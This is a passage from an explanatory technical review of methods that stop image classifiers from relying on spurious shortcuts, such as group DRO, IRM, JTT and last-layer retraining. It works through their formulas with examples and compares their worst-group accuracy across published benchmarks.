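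The trade-off can be avoided. Li and colleagues proposed a method that trains a separate last layer on each kind of altered image, such as images with swapped backgrounds, and combines the layers' predictions. On UrbanCars, its accuracy was 96.7% on images like the training data, and fell by 2.1 percentage points on unusual backgrounds, 2.7 on unusual objects and 5.9 when both were unusual. The method doesn't need shortcut labels for individual images, but the developer has to know in advance which kinds of shortcut to alter.

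## How do debiasing methods work, and what information do they need?

A developer who knows which group each training image belongs to can give rare groups more weight in training. But group labels are expensive, and developers can't collect them for a shortcut they haven't noticed. Many debiasing methods therefore try to get a similar effect with fewer labels.

### Reweighting and subsampling

Reweighting makes all groups count equally in the loss. In Waterbirds, it gives each of the 3,498 landbirds on land a weight of 1.4 and each of the 56 waterbirds on land a weight of 86. Sagawa and colleagues achieved the same effect on average by drawing training images from every group with equal probability.

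Subsampling cuts every group to the size of the smallest, which makes the label and the spurious attribute independent in the training data. It also discards more than 95% of the training images in both Waterbirds, where 224 of 4,795 remain, and the CelebA hair-colour task, where 5,548 of 162,770 remain.

A variant that needs no group labels balances only the classes. *Contrastive Adapters for Foundation Model Group Robustness* (2022) includes it among its comparisons. In CelebA, this balancing raises blond men's share of the total weight from 0.9% to 2.9%. In Waterbirds, the background still predicts the class, because 95% of the waterbirds are still on water.

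Equal weights don't guarantee equal losses, since some groups are harder to classify than others. Sagawa and colleagues prove that when the loss is a convex function of the model's parameters, some set of fixed weights can produce the classifier with the lowest possible worst-group loss. But finding those weights is as hard as minimizing the worst-group loss directly, and the proof doesn't cover neural networks, whose loss is not convex. In a nonconvex counterexample with two data points, the lowest achievable worst-case loss is 0.6, while every choice of fixed weights gives a model with a worst-case loss of 1.0.

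### Group distributionally robust optimisation

Group distributionally robust optimisation (group DRO) adjusts the weights during training. Its objective is to minimise the largest of the group losses L_g, where L_g is the average loss on group g. The algorithm keeps a weight q_g for each group, with the weights adding up to 1, and alternates between two updates. It first raises the weights of groups with high losses:

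q_g ← q_g exp(η L_g) / Σₕ qₕ exp(η Lₕ)

Here η is a step size, and the sum runs over all groups. The algorithm then changes the model's parameters to lower the weighted loss, Σ q_g L_g. The table shows one update of the weights, using invented losses and η = 1.

| Group | Weight before | Loss | Weight × exp(loss) | Weight after | Weight in ordinary training |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Landbird on land | 25% | 0.1 | 0.276 | 12.8% | 73.0% |
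| Landbird on water | 25% | 0.6 | 0.456 | 21.1% | 3.8% |
| Waterbird on land | 25% | 1.5 | 1.120 | 51.9% | 1.2% |
| Waterbird on water | 25% | 0.2 | 0.305 | 14.2% | 22.0% |

Step sizes used in practice are much smaller. Bartelds, Nandi and colleagues tried 0.001 and 0.0001 for speech recognition in *CTC-DRO* (2025). At 0.001, one step would raise the weight on waterbirds on land only from 25% to 25.02%, and reaching the weights in the table would take a thousand steps with unchanged losses. The textbook *Trustworthy Machine Learning* (2023) introduces group DRO through a simpler algorithm, which trains only on the group that currently has the highest loss. Sagawa and colleagues found that gradual updates made training more stable.

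The update assumes that a high loss means the model could do better on that group. Bartelds and colleagues trained speech recognition models with languages as the groups, and Spanish received a large weight because its recordings were long, although it was among the languages the models recognised best. If training cannot bring a group's loss below the others, that group eventually receives all the weight. To prevent this, Bartelds and colleagues divide each loss in the update by q_g + α, where q_g is the group's weight and α is a constant, so that a weight grows more slowly once it is large. The same problem could arise with images, for instance if one group's pictures are blurred or wrongly labelled.

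Group DRO also needs strong regularisation, meaning some constraint that stops the network from fitting every training image. Otherwise a large network can memorise the minority images, as it can under reweighting. All the group losses then approach zero, and the weights have nothing left to correct. With the usual settings on CelebA, Sagawa and colleagues' group DRO model classified every training image correctly but got only 41.1% of the worst group right in the test, exactly the same as ERM. (On Waterbirds it did do better than ERM, but still poorly.)

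Making the penalty on large weights a thousand times stronger lowered worst-group accuracy to 93.4% on the training images but raised it to 86.7% on the test images. The same penalty did not help ERM, whose worst-group accuracy was about 40% in training and 38% in the test. Under ERM, a network that can't fit every training image adds least to its loss by misclassifying the smallest group. Stopping training early had much the same effect as the penalty.

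Even with a strong penalty, accuracy on the smallest group in Waterbirds was 15.4 points lower in testing than in training, compared with 1.0 point lower for the largest group. Sagawa and colleagues therefore added C/√n_g to each group's loss, where n_g is the number of training images in the group and C is a constant to tune. With C = 2, this adds 0.27 to the loss for waterbirds on land and 0.03 for landbirds on land, so training continues to give extra weight to the small group after its training loss has fallen. The adjustment raised worst-group accuracy on Waterbirds from 84.6% to 90.5%.

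### Invariant risk minimisation

Arjovsky and colleagues proposed invariant risk minimisation (IRM) in the paper that introduced Coloured MNIST. IRM tries to find features whose relationship with the class label is the same in every training environment. It requires images from several environments, such as different hospitals, and a record of which environment each image came from, but it does not require knowledge of the spurious attribute.

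Let R_e(f) be the average loss of a classifier f in environment e. IRM minimises

Σₑ [ R_e(f) + λ (∂R_e(w·f)/∂w at w = 1)² ]

The number w multiplies the classifier's scores, and λ sets the strength of the penalty. The derivative is zero when scaling all the scores slightly up or down would not lower the loss in that environment. The penalty is therefore zero only if the same classifier is well calibrated, in this limited sense, in every environment.

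In Coloured MNIST, for example, colour agrees with the label 80% of the time in one training set and 90% in the other. If a classifier uses only colour and assigns probability π to its answer, the derivative with the usual logistic loss is s(π − p_e), where s = ln(π/(1 − π)) is the size of the score and p_e is the share of answers that are right in environment e. At π = 0.85, the derivatives are 0.087 and −0.087, so the penalty, which is the sum of their squares, is 0.015. A classifier that uses only the digit's shape is right 75% of the time in both sets, so its penalty is zero at π = 0.75.

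The colour classifier still has the lower ordinary loss, 0.85 against 1.12 when summed over the two sets. The shape classifier has the lower total of loss and λ-weighted penalty only if λ is above about 19. If colour agreed with the label 85% of the time in both sets, the colour classifier's penalty would also be zero, and IRM would favour colour as ERM does. IRM works only if the association between colour and label varies between the environments.

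### Just Train Twice

Developers often have neither group labels nor useful environments. Liu, Haghgoo and colleagues (2021), in *Just Train Twice*, use the mistakes of an ordinary classifier as a substitute. Their method, JTT, works as follows:

1. Train a first model with ERM for a small number of steps, T.
2. Collect the training images that it misclassifies in an error set, E.
3. Train a second model from the start, counting each image in E λ_up times and every other image once.

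Training of the first model has to stop early, because a fully trained network would classify every training image correctly and leave the error set empty. Early in training, a network tends to have learned the shortcut but not yet the exceptions, so its errors fall mostly on minority groups.

Garg, Aïvodji and colleagues (2026), in *Discovering Latent Groups for Robust Classification*, give a formula for how well this works. Suppose that a share ρ of the images follow the association, and that the first model gives the answer suggested by the spurious attribute except in a share ε of cases. The proportion of minority images in the error set is then

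(1 − ε)(1 − ρ) / [ερ + (1 − ε)(1 − ρ)]

Suppose the shortcut matches the label in 95% of training images (ρ = 0.95) and the first model departs from the shortcut in 2% of cases (ε = 0.02). Out of 1,000 training images, the first model would misclassify 49 of the 50 minority images and 19 of the 950 majority images, so minority images would make up 72% of the error set. If each image in the error set is then repeated 20 times (λ_up = 20), minority images would make up 43% of the second model's training data, up from 5%. But if the first model departs from the shortcut in 10% of cases, only 32% of the error set comes from minority groups. JTT therefore depends on a first model that is biased enough towards the shortcut. Mislabelled or hard images will also enter the error set.

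Learning from Failure, an earlier method that Liu and colleagues describe, trains two models side by side. The first uses the loss (1 − pᵏ)/k, where p is the probability it assigns to the correct label and k is a constant between 0 and 1. This loss puts more emphasis on images that the model already gets right, which deepens its reliance on the shortcut. The second model gives each image the weight

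W = log p_B / (log p_B + log p_D)

where p_B and p_D are the probabilities that the biased and the second model assign to the correct label. For a cow on sand with p_B = 0.1 and p_D = 0.5, the weight is 0.77. For a cow on grass with p_B = 0.95 and p_D = 0.7, it is 0.13. JTT is simpler because it picks its images once, whereas these weights change throughout training.

### Retraining only the last layer

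If the features that feed into a network's last layer already describe the bird as well as the background, a developer can correct the classifier by changing only the final weights. Kirichenko, Izmailov and Wilson (2022), in *Last Layer Re-Training is Sufficient for Robustness to Spurious Correlations*, call this deep feature reweighting (DFR):

1. Train the whole network with ERM.
2. Remove the last layer and keep the rest fixed.
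3. Take a small set of images with group labels, and subsample it so that all groups are the same size.
4. Compute the features of these images and fit a new last layer to them by logistic regression.

In Waterbirds, the balanced set has 532 validation images, 133 from each group, but a ResNet-50 produces 2,048 features. Kirichenko and colleagues therefore use a penalty that sets many weights to zero, and they average the regression results over ten random balanced subsets. Training images worked less well than held-out images, probably because the network had already fitted them and its features made them look easier to classify than new ones.

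Balancing the images doesn't always require group labels. Kirichenko and colleagues also retrained the last layer of an ImageNet classifier on ImageNet-9 composites with random backgrounds, which are independent of the object by construction. This reduced the classifier's reliance on backgrounds.

#### Evidence that networks encode the core feature

DFR can work only if a network learns the core feature during ordinary training. To check this, Kirichenko and colleagues trained networks on versions of Waterbirds that varied in how strongly bird type was associated with background. They tested the networks on birds with their backgrounds and on the same kind of birds against plain grey. The table gives worst-group accuracy.

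| Training images | Test birds with backgrounds | Test birds on grey |
|---|---|---|
| 50% of birds on their usual background | 91.9% | 94.7% |
| 95% on their usual background | 73.8% | 93.7% |
| 100% on their usual background | 38.4% | 94.0% |
| Birds on grey only | 75.2% | 95.5% |

The network trained only on birds against their usual backgrounds did very badly when the background was misleading, but nearly as well as any other network when there was no background. This suggests it had features for recognising the birds, but the background outweighed them. These networks were pretrained on ImageNet, so some of the bird features may have existed before training on Waterbirds.

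A second experiment used networks without pretraining. Each image showed a handwritten 0 or 1 above a harder picture, much like the images Shah and colleagues used to demonstrate simplicity bias. When the digit always matched the label in training, the networks relied on it entirely and got 0% of the worst group right. Yet when the harder picture was another digit or an item of clothing, a new last layer trained on balanced data could classify it with high accuracy from the same features. For pictures of cars and trucks, retraining the last layer failed when the digit always matched the label, but it worked well once the digit didn't match in 1% of the training images.

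This result doesn't contradict Shah and colleagues, who measured which features determine a network's answers. A network can encode a feature but give it almost no weight. However, the balanced data supply new information, so the experiment shows that the feature is recoverable without showing that ordinary training would ever have used it.

Izmailov, Kirichenko and colleagues asked in *On Feature Learning in the Presence of Spurious Correlations* (2022) whether group DRO learns better features than ERM or just weights them better. On Waterbirds, worst-group accuracy was 68.8% for ERM and 90.6% for group DRO. After they retrained the last layer of both networks on the same balanced data, it was 91.1% for ERM and 90.0% for group DRO. Across six image and text datasets, no method they tried beat ERM by more than one or two points after retraining. Most of group DRO's benefit in these experiments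 therefore came from the last layer. Architecture and pretraining affected the features much more than the debiasing method did.

Retraining only the last layer, as DFR does, is not always enough. Le, Schlötterer and Seifert (2023), in *Is Last Layer Re-Training Truly Sufficient for Robustness to Spurious Correlations?*, examined individual neurons in a network trained on skin images, some of which showed coloured patches stuck to the skin. Some neurons responded to the lesion and others to the patch, and DFR could keep the first kind and discard the second. But a few neurons responded to the lesion when there was no patch and to the patch when there was one. No choice of last-layer weights can separate two signals that share a neuron, unless other neurons compensate. The evidence comes from heatmaps of selected examples, so it doesn't show how common such neurons are. Hameed, Nanfack and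 Belilovsky (2024), in *Not Only the Last-Layer Features for Spurious Correlations*, point out that a network can also lose useful information before the last layer, so they select features from all the layers and retrain a classifier on those.

### Removing the attribute from the features

Another approach is to change the features so that they no longer reveal the spurious attribute. In adversarial training, an encoder turns the image into features z, one classifier predicts the label from z, and a second classifier, the adversary, predicts the attribute from z. Müller and Berens (2026), in *Mitigating Shortcut Learning via Feature Disentanglement in Medical Imaging*, write the loss as

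L = L_label − λ L_attribute

where both terms are ordinary classification losses. The adversary learns to make L_attribute small, while the encoder learns to make it large and L_label small. Software usually implements this with a gradient reversal layer, which leaves the features unchanged on the way to the adversary but flips the sign of the correction on its way back to the encoder. If training succeeds, even the best adversary can't recover the attribute from the features.

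Latent splitting keeps the attribute but confines it to its own part of the features. The encoder produces two sets of features, z₁ for predicting the label and z₂ for predicting the attribute, and the loss penalises dependence between them:

L = ½(L_label + L_attribute) + λ D(z₁, z₂)

Müller and Berens compare three choices of D. Distance correlation measures whether images that are far apart in z₁ also tend to be far apart in z₂, and is zero only if the two are independent. Mutual information is also zero only if they are independent, but a separate network has to estimate it during training. Maximum mean discrepancy measures whether two sets of features have the same distribution. Two identical copies of the same features have the same distribution but depend on each other completely, so a low value is weaker evidence that the split has worked.

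Both approaches can damage the core feature when the association in the training data is strong. If 95% of cows are on grass and 95% of camels are on sand, a feature that identifies the animal perfectly also predicts the background with 95% accuracy. The adversary can use this feature, so training the encoder against the adversary tends to degrade it. The dependence penalty has the same effect. Rebalancing the groups removes this problem, which may be why Müller and Berens got their best results by combining oversampling of rare groups with latent splitting or adversarial training.

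#### Projection along a concept direction

A developer can also remove an attribute from a trained network. The first step is to find a direction v in the feature space, called a concept activation vector, that represents the attribute. Delzer and Bender describe two ways to find it. One is to train a linear classifier to separate images with the attribute from images without it, and use its weights. The other, which is less sensitive to noise, is to divide the covariance between the features and the attribute by the attribute's variance. In either case, all the images should come from one class, because otherwise v would partly represent the label.

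A method called P-ClArC then replaces the features a of every image with

a′ = a − v(vᵀa) + v(vᵀz̄)

where v has length 1 and z̄ is the average of the images without the attribute. The formula removes the component of a along v and puts the average component in its place, so all images look equally free of the attribute to the later layers.

This can also damage the core feature. Suppose a network has one feature for the object and a second for a watermark, with a = (2, 1) and z̄ = (1, 0). If v is (0, 1), the result is (2, 0), which removes only the watermark. But if the estimate is off and v is (0.6, 0.8), the result is (1.16, −0.12), and the object feature shrinks by 42%.

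RR-ClArC, a related method, trains the network further, with an extra term in the loss:

L = L_label + λ (∇ₐf · v)²

The gradient ∇ₐf measures how the network's output changes with the features, so the extra term penalises changes in the output as the features move along v. Unlike the projection, the penalty can apply to only some classes, which helps when an attribute is misleading for one class but informative for another.

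### Counterfactual images

A developer can add images that break the spurious association instead of changing how the network uses its existing training images. For example, they can paste objects onto random backgrounds, but this requires knowing that the background is the problem.

Counterfactual knowledge distillation (CFKD) uses the classifier itself to find out what to change. Delzer and Bender describe the steps:

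1. For each image, a generative model makes a small, realistic change that reverses the classifier's answer.
2. A teacher, usually a human expert, decides whether the change really altered the class.
3. If it did not, the new image joins the training data with its original label.
4. The classifier trains on the enlarged data, and the process can start again.

Suppose a classifier is meant to recognise smiles but relies on a watermark. The generator may flip the classifier's prediction from "not smiling" to "smiling" by darkening the watermark and leaving the mouth alone. The teacher still labels the face "not smiling", so the image becomes a new training example of an unsmiling face with a dark watermark, a combination that was rare. If the generator changes the mouth instead, the teacher also labels the face "smiling", and the method discards the image because it would only add to a majority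 group.

CFKD can work even when the training data contain no exceptions to the spurious correlation, whereas DFR and group DRO need examples of every group. CFKD needs no group labels, but somebody has to judge a generated version of every image, and the generator has to be able to change one thing at a time. It also needs many more counterfactuals when there are many classes, since each one covers only one change of class. Developers can track progress by the share of counterfactuals that the teacher accepts, which should approach 100% as the classifier stops using the shortcut.

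### Inferring unknown groups

JTT uses a network's errors to guess which images belong to minority groups, and several other methods aim to guess more accurately. GEORGE, as Garg and colleagues describe it, clusters the features of an ordinary network and uses the clusters as groups for group DRO. EIIL searches for the division of the training data that maximises the IRM penalty. XRM trains one network on each half of the data and uses each network to find images in the other half that it confidently misclassifies, which avoids the problem of memorised training images. Spread Spurious Attribute uses a small number of real group labels to train a model that predicts the rest, then applies group DRO.

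*Let Samples Speak* (Li, Liu and colleagues, 2025) presents NSF, a method that averages the features of each class and flags an image if its features are closer to another class's average than to its own class's. Suppose, as in the paper's theoretical model, that each image has a background feature, which is B for grass and −B for sand, and a core feature, which is 1 for cows and −1 for camels. If B = 1.5, and 95% of cows are on grass and 95% of camels are on sand, the average features are (1.35, 1) for cows and (−1.35, −1) for camels. A cow on sand, at (−1.5, 1), has a squared distance of 8.1 from the cow average and 4.0 from the camel average, so NSF flags it.

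With B = 1, the cow on sand would be closer to the other cows, and the method would miss it. In this model, the method finds exceptions only if B is above about 1.05, that is, when the spurious feature is stronger than the core feature. Li, Liu and colleagues argue that this is also when a classifier becomes biased. That seems doubtful, because a weaker spurious feature can still cause errors on images where the core feature is unclear.

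A later method from the same group, CHORD, relaxes this requirement (Li, Liu and colleagues, 2026, *Let Samples Sing in Chorus*). It is based on the idea that an attribute hidden in one network's features may stand out in another's. CHORD uses several pretrained networks to generate candidate splits of each class into two parts. It then rescales the features of the classifier being corrected so that the two parts become more alike. If this moves an outlying image back to its own class, CHORD treats it as a likely minority image and uses it more often when retraining the last layer.

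Garg and colleagues make the inferred groups part of the classifier. Their neural classification tree sends misclassified training images to a "hard" branch, retrains with the branches as extra classes, and can repeat the split. In Waterbirds, 82% of the landbirds on water ended up in hard branches. At test time, the branch shows which inferred group the classifier puts a new image in.

#### Clustering heatmaps

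None of these methods shows what the shortcut is. Spectral relevance analysis (SpRAy) is meant to let a person identify it. SpRAy starts with a heatmap for every image. Delzer and Bender compute these heatmaps by relevance propagation, which works backwards from the network's output to the pixels, dividing each neuron's relevance among the neurons that feed into it in proportion to their contributions.

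SpRAy then measures the similarity of each pair of heatmaps hᵢ and hⱼ, for example as

sᵢⱼ = exp(−‖hᵢ − hⱼ‖² / 2σ²)

where σ sets how quickly similarity falls with distance. The similarities define a network of images, and a standard technique called spectral clustering finds groups that are closely connected within it. A person looks at each cluster, decides what the classifier is using there, and gives all its images the same attribute label. In a version of MNIST where half of the zeros were red and all other digits were white, the zeros fell into two clear clusters, one where the network used colour and one where it used shape.

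Pixel heatmaps can't separate two attributes that occupy the same place, such as an object's shape and its colour. SpRAy can use relevance in deeper layers, where different neurons may represent the two attributes, but relevance maps from these layers are harder for a person to read. Delzer and Bender found that SpRAy performed poorly on complex attributes and very small minority groups, which are the cases where developers most need help.

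More generally, explanations can miss a shortcut nobody is looking for. In *Post hoc Explanations may be Ineffective for Detecting Unknown Spurious Correlation*, Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues (2022) planted artefacts in training images and confirmed that the resulting models relied on them. They then tested three kinds of explanation: heatmaps, concept activation scores, and rankings of the training images that most influenced an answer. The explanations were ineffective when the user did not know what the artefact was, especially if it was hard to see, such as a blurred background. Heatmaps also sometimes indicated that a model relied on an artefact when it did not.

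Adebayo and colleagues did not show that clustering thousands of heatmaps fails in the same way, and a pattern may be easier to spot in a cluster than in a single image. But a person still has to interpret each cluster. Concept directions have a more basic limit, because the developer must already know which concept to test.

### Which labels each method needs

Developers can use group labels to train the network, to fit part of it on held-out data, as in DFR, or to choose between finished models on validation data. Papers often say a method needs no group labels when it needs none for training. Kirichenko and colleagues note that nearly all such methods still use them for validation, and Liu and colleagues found that group labels were essential for tuning JTT. Without them, a developer would have to choose JTT's hyperparameters, T and λ_up, by average accuracy, which favours models that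 rely on the shortcut.

In the table, "depends" means that the algorithm runs without group labels for validation, but the developer needs some way to choose its settings.

| Method | Training | Fitting on held-out data | Validation |
|---|---|---|---|
| ERM | No | No | No |
| Reweighting, subsampling | Yes | No | Usually |
| Group DRO | Yes | No | Yes |
| IRM | Environment labels instead | No | Depends |
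| JTT, EIIL | No | No | Yes |
| DFR | No | Yes | Yes |
| Spread Spurious Attribute | No | Yes | Yes |
| Adversarial training and latent splitting, as in Müller and Berens (2026) | Yes | No | Depends |
| P-ClArC and RR-ClArC, as in Delzer and Bender (2026) | For a representative subset | No | Yes |
| CFKD, as in Delzer and Bender (2026) | No, but a teacher judges generated images | No | No |
| GEORGE | No | No | No |
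| NSF (2025), CHORD (2026) | No | No | Depends |
| Neural classification trees (2026) | No | No | No |

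## Do debiasing methods beat ordinary training in fair comparisons?

On Waterbirds and CelebA, several methods that use group labels beat ERM by 20 points or more in worst-group accuracy, even with the same kind of network and similar tuning. Methods without group labels have a smaller and less reliable advantage. This is hard to see in the papers that propose new methods, because those papers differ in their networks, tuning effort, and ways of choosing the final model. Other researchers have therefore rerun the methods under common rules.

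### Methods that know only the source of each image

*In Search of Lost Domain Generalization* (Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz, 2020) compared ERM with eight methods for domain generalisation, in which a model learns from several sources of images, called domains, and then classifies images from a new one. The test suite, DomainBed, has seven datasets, including Coloured MNIST and the Terra Incognita camera-trap pictures. The methods can use the domain of each training image but have no group labels. The eight include IRM and a version of group DRO that uses domains in place of groups.

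For each method and test domain, they tried 20 random settings of the hyperparameters. They repeated the whole study twice with new random choices, training 45,900 networks in total. They also compared three sources of validation images for choosing among the 20 settings: the training domains, each training domain in turn after leaving it out of training, and the test domain itself, which a developer would not normally have.

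| Source of validation images | ERM, all datasets | Best other method, all datasets | ERM, Coloured MNIST | IRM, Coloured MNIST |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Training domains | 67.0% | 67.2% | 52.0% | 51.8% |
| Left-out training domains | 63.8% | 64.7% | 34.2% | 36.3% |
| Test domain | 68.9% | 69.4% | 58.5% | 70.2% |

Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz found that no method beat the average accuracy of ordinary training (ERM) by more than one point, whichever validation images they used. ERM also beat the best published results on the four datasets where they made that comparison, for instance by 67.5% to 65.5% on Office-Home. They attribute ERM's results to a larger network, strong data augmentation and careful tuning, and accept that other methods might benefit from the same improvements. Some of the advantage that earlier papers reported over ERM probably came from comparing against a weak version of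 it.

IRM had a large lead on Coloured MNIST, which IRM's inventors designed to demonstrate the method, but only when the validation images came from the test domain. In two of the three domains, colour predicts the label better than shape does, so a network that uses colour scores higher on validation images from those domains. Even with validation images from the test domain, IRM averaged 69.0% on the other six datasets, compared with 70.7% for ERM. Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz conclude that a method is incomplete until its inventors specify how to choose its hyperparameters.

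This study leaves open whether debiasing can help, because in most of the DomainBed datasets the main change is in the kind of image, for example from photographs to cartoons, and nobody has identified a spurious attribute that the methods could use.

### Simple balancing and equal tuning

In *Simple data balancing achieves competitive worst-group-accuracy*, Idrissi, Arjovsky and colleagues (2022) compared subsampling and reweighting with more elaborate methods on datasets with known groups. They found that simple balancing did about as well, trained faster and added no hyperparameters. They also found that group labels mattered more for choosing the model than for training it.

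In the same year, Shrestha, Kafle and Kanan's *An Investigation of Critical Issues in Bias Mitigation Techniques* tested seven methods with the same architecture and the same rule for choosing hyperparameters. The results depended heavily on the tuning data, and the methods performed poorly when there were several spurious attributes at once, much as they did on UrbanCars.

Lee, Lee and colleagues (2022), in *Improving Evaluation of Debiasing in Image Classification*, reviewed four earlier papers and found that three did not specify how their authors had chosen the hyperparameters and the final model. They proposed choosing every model by

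2AC / (A + C)

where A is the accuracy on validation images that follow the association and C is the accuracy on the exceptions. A model with A = 95% and C = 20% scores only 33%. Its plain accuracy would be 91% on a validation set with 5% exceptions.

With this rule, they compared ERM with eight methods on four datasets, varying the share of exceptions in the training data from 0.5% to 20%. Three of the methods, including Learning from Failure, use neither group labels nor prior knowledge of the kind of shortcut. On Coloured MNIST with 0.5% exceptions, these three reached 60% to 67% accuracy on a balanced test set, while ERM reached 35%. With 20% exceptions, ERM reached 92.8% and did better than all three.

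Lee and colleagues emphasise that the label-free methods fail to beat ERM consistently when exceptions are common. But in their Waterbirds results, most of these methods did worse than ERM even when exceptions were rare. With 0.5% exceptions, the three methods scored 59.8%, 66.6% and 61.7%, while ERM scored 64.2%. Softcon, which requires knowing the kind of shortcut in advance, scored 78.0%.

### Large gains when the groups are known

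Yang and colleagues' *Change is Hard* is the broadest of these comparisons. Their suite, SubpopBench, covers 20 methods and 12 datasets of images, text and medical data, and they trained more than 10,000 models. *Spurious Correlation-Aware Embedding Regularization for Worst-Group Robustness* (Park, Kim and colleagues, 2025) reprints the SubpopBench scores on three image benchmarks, all with a pretrained ResNet-50. The table gives worst-group accuracy.

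| Method | Group labels used in fitting the model | Waterbirds | CelebA | MetaShift |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ERM | None | 69.1% | 62.6% | 82.6% |
| JTT | None | 72.0% | 70.0% | 83.6% |
| Learning from Failure | None | 75.2% | 53.0% | 73.1% |
| Reweighting | Training images, apparently | 86.9% | 89.7% | 85.6% |
| Group DRO | Training images | 78.6% | 89.0% | 85.6% |
| DFR | Held-out images | 91.0% | 90.4% | 85.4% |

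The reweighting that Park and colleagues describe as balancing only the classes probably balanced the groups. In their runs on Coloured MNIST, it raised worst-group accuracy from 30.9% to 73.4%. The two classes in that dataset are nearly the same size, so balancing them could hardly have produced that gain.

These are strong results for debiasing. DFR beat ERM by 22 points on Waterbirds and 28 on CelebA, far more than the variation between repeated runs, while average accuracy on CelebA fell modestly, from 95.1% to 91.9%. The scores also support Idrissi and colleagues, because reweighting did as well as group DRO on two benchmarks and better on Waterbirds. On MetaShift, where ERM already does fairly well, no method in the table gained more than three points. JTT's gain on CelebA is uncertain because its standard deviation across three runs was 10 points.

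More recent methods have slightly higher scores. Park and colleagues' own method, SCER, extends group DRO by penalizing the last layer for using differences between groups of the same class. It reached 91.2% on Waterbirds, 91.4% on CelebA and 86.7% on MetaShift. Its lead over DFR on Waterbirds is 0.2 points, which is within the variation between runs.

*Dual-Branch Cross-Projection Debiasing through Diffusion-based Disentanglement* (Zhao, He and colleagues, 2026) presents D2CP, which infers groups using an image generator and then applies group DRO to them. The experiments use a vision transformer, ViT-B/16, with its original weights fixed. The table gives worst-group accuracies from the paper. The ERM and D2CP scores are the paper's own results, and the others come from the papers that introduced those methods.

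| Method | Group labels in training | Waterbirds | CelebA |
|---|---|---|---|
| ERM | No | 75.0% | 67.4% |
| XRM (2024) | No | 88.1% | 89.1% |
| D2CP (2026) | No | 90.8% | 91.8% |
| CPT (2024) | Yes | 93.5% | 92.0% |

Small differences between scores from separate papers mean little. Group DRO's worst-group accuracy on Waterbirds, for example, is 78.6% in Yang and colleagues' comparison, 86.5% in the table that Zhao and colleagues compiled, and 90.7% in a version with early stopping that Park and colleagues quote. This 12-point range for a single method is much larger than the differences between the leading methods.

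Zhao and colleagues ran a more informative test within their study. They trained part of their method with random labels for the spurious attribute, then with the labels they had inferred, and then with the true labels. Worst-group accuracy on Waterbirds was 75.3% with random labels, 83.3% with inferred ones and 90.4% with true ones. The corresponding figures on CelebA were 68.5%, 88.7% and 89.8%. With random labels, the method performed close to ERM, so most of the gain must come from information about the groups. Inferred labels worked nearly as well as true ones on CelebA but not on Waterbirds.

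### Group labels in model selection

Park and colleagues state that they choose the final model for every method by worst-group accuracy. This requires group labels, even for methods that use none in training, such as JTT and Learning from Failure. Zhao and colleagues also choose by worst-group accuracy on the validation set, although they describe D2CP as needing no group annotations during training. Using the same rule for every method, including ERM, makes a comparison fairer, but the scores then don't show how a method would perform for a developer who has no group labels.

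This kind of model selection can involve a lot of hidden supervision. In Waterbirds, it uses group labels for 1,199 validation images, compared with 4,795 images in the training set. A developer who has those labels could also use them for DFR, which fits a new last layer to a balanced subset of the same images. A fair evaluation of a "label-free" method that relies on labelled validation data therefore compares it with DFR as well as ERM. In Yang and colleagues' comparison, JTT scored 3 points higher than ERM on Waterbirds but 19 points lower than DFR.

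Ignoring the group labels on the Waterbirds validation set doesn't entirely remove the supervision, because Sagawa and colleagues balanced the backgrounds in it. Even average accuracy on that set would reveal a classifier that used only the background.

Yang and colleagues found that choosing the model by accuracy on its worst class, which requires only the ordinary labels, worked surprisingly well as a partial substitute for using group labels. This makes sense for CelebA, where an ordinary classifier misses many blond people of both sexes because blond hair is rare. But it can't be a general solution, because if both classes are the same size and the shortcut works equally well for both, a classifier that relies on it can have high accuracy on each class.

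### When the exceptions are very rare

Even true group labels are less useful when a group has few images. Park and colleagues varied how often colour matched the class in Coloured MNIST, with 30,000 training images in each version. When colour matched the class in 95% of images, group DRO had a worst-group accuracy of 70.7%. At 99%, where the smallest group had 138 images, its accuracy was 38.7%. SCER's worst-group accuracy fell from 72.8% to 56.0%, and ERM's was about 10% or less in both cases.

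Rare exceptions also make it hard to choose a model. Suppose a model's true accuracy on a minority group is 80%, and the validation set contains only two images from that group. If the errors are independent, the possible results are:

- Both right, a measured accuracy of 100%: 0.8 × 0.8 = 64% probability
- One right, a measured accuracy of 50%: 2 × 0.8 × 0.2 = 32% probability
- Neither right, a measured accuracy of 0%: 0.2 × 0.2 = 4% probability

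A worse model, with a true accuracy of 50%, gets both images right a quarter of the time. If the two models' errors are also independent of each other, the worse model has an 11% chance of scoring higher than the better one and a 33% chance of tying with it. As a developer tries more models, a bad one becomes more likely to get both images right by luck.

Delzer and Bender compared five methods under these conditions in April 2026. They built two versions each of four datasets, with 800 training images and 200 validation images in each version:

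- *Squares*, artificial images in which the label is the brightness of a small square and the spurious attribute is the brightness of the background
- *Smiling*, CelebA faces with a watermark whose opacity goes along with smiling
- *Blond*, the CelebA hair-colour task
- *Camelyon17*, tissue images from two hospitals whose images have different colour casts, with cancer as the label

In the symmetric versions, 98% of each class follows the association, so each of the two minority groups has 8 training images and 2 validation images. In the asymmetric versions, one class is evenly split on the attribute and 98% of the other class has the same attribute value, which leaves one minority group of the same size. The ninth dataset, *Follicles*, has 1,507 real images of ovarian follicles. The label is the growth stage, which should depend on the layers of cells around the follicle, but larger follicles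 are usually at the later stage. The smallest group in *Follicles* has 93 training images.

For each dataset, Delzer and Bender trained a ResNet-18 from scratch with ERM, then used each method to correct that same network. On symmetric Camelyon17, the uncorrected network classified 99.0% of the validation images correctly, but only 55.3% of a balanced test set and 9.2% of that set's worst group.

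The table gives the mean of the four group accuracies on the test data. Every method used true group labels except CFKD, which needs none. The last two rows average the results over all nine datasets.

| Dataset | ERM | CFKD | RR-ClArC | P-ClArC | Group DRO | DFR |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Squares, symmetric | 51.1% | 94.5% | 79.6% | 78.6% | 61.3% | 52.1% |
| Squares, asymmetric | 68.1% | 91.5% | 92.4% | 85.2% | 77.1% | 73.9% |
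| Smiling, symmetric | 51.3% | 79.6% | 68.7% | 65.9% | 56.3% | 57.5% |
| Smiling, asymmetric | 59.4% | 86.6% | 80.5% | 65.6% | 64.0% | 58.2% |
| Blond, symmetric | 72.7% | 79.1% | 74.5% | 74.4% | 73.0% | 73.1% |
| Blond, asymmetric | 76.2% | 87.2% | 78.6% | 77.1% | 77.2% | 76.9% |
| Camelyon17, symmetric | 55.3% | 78.7% | 81.3% | 72.1% | 72.6% | 63.2% |
| Camelyon17, asymmetric | 75.4% | 75.4% | 75.1% | 81.5% | 81.0% | 81.8% |
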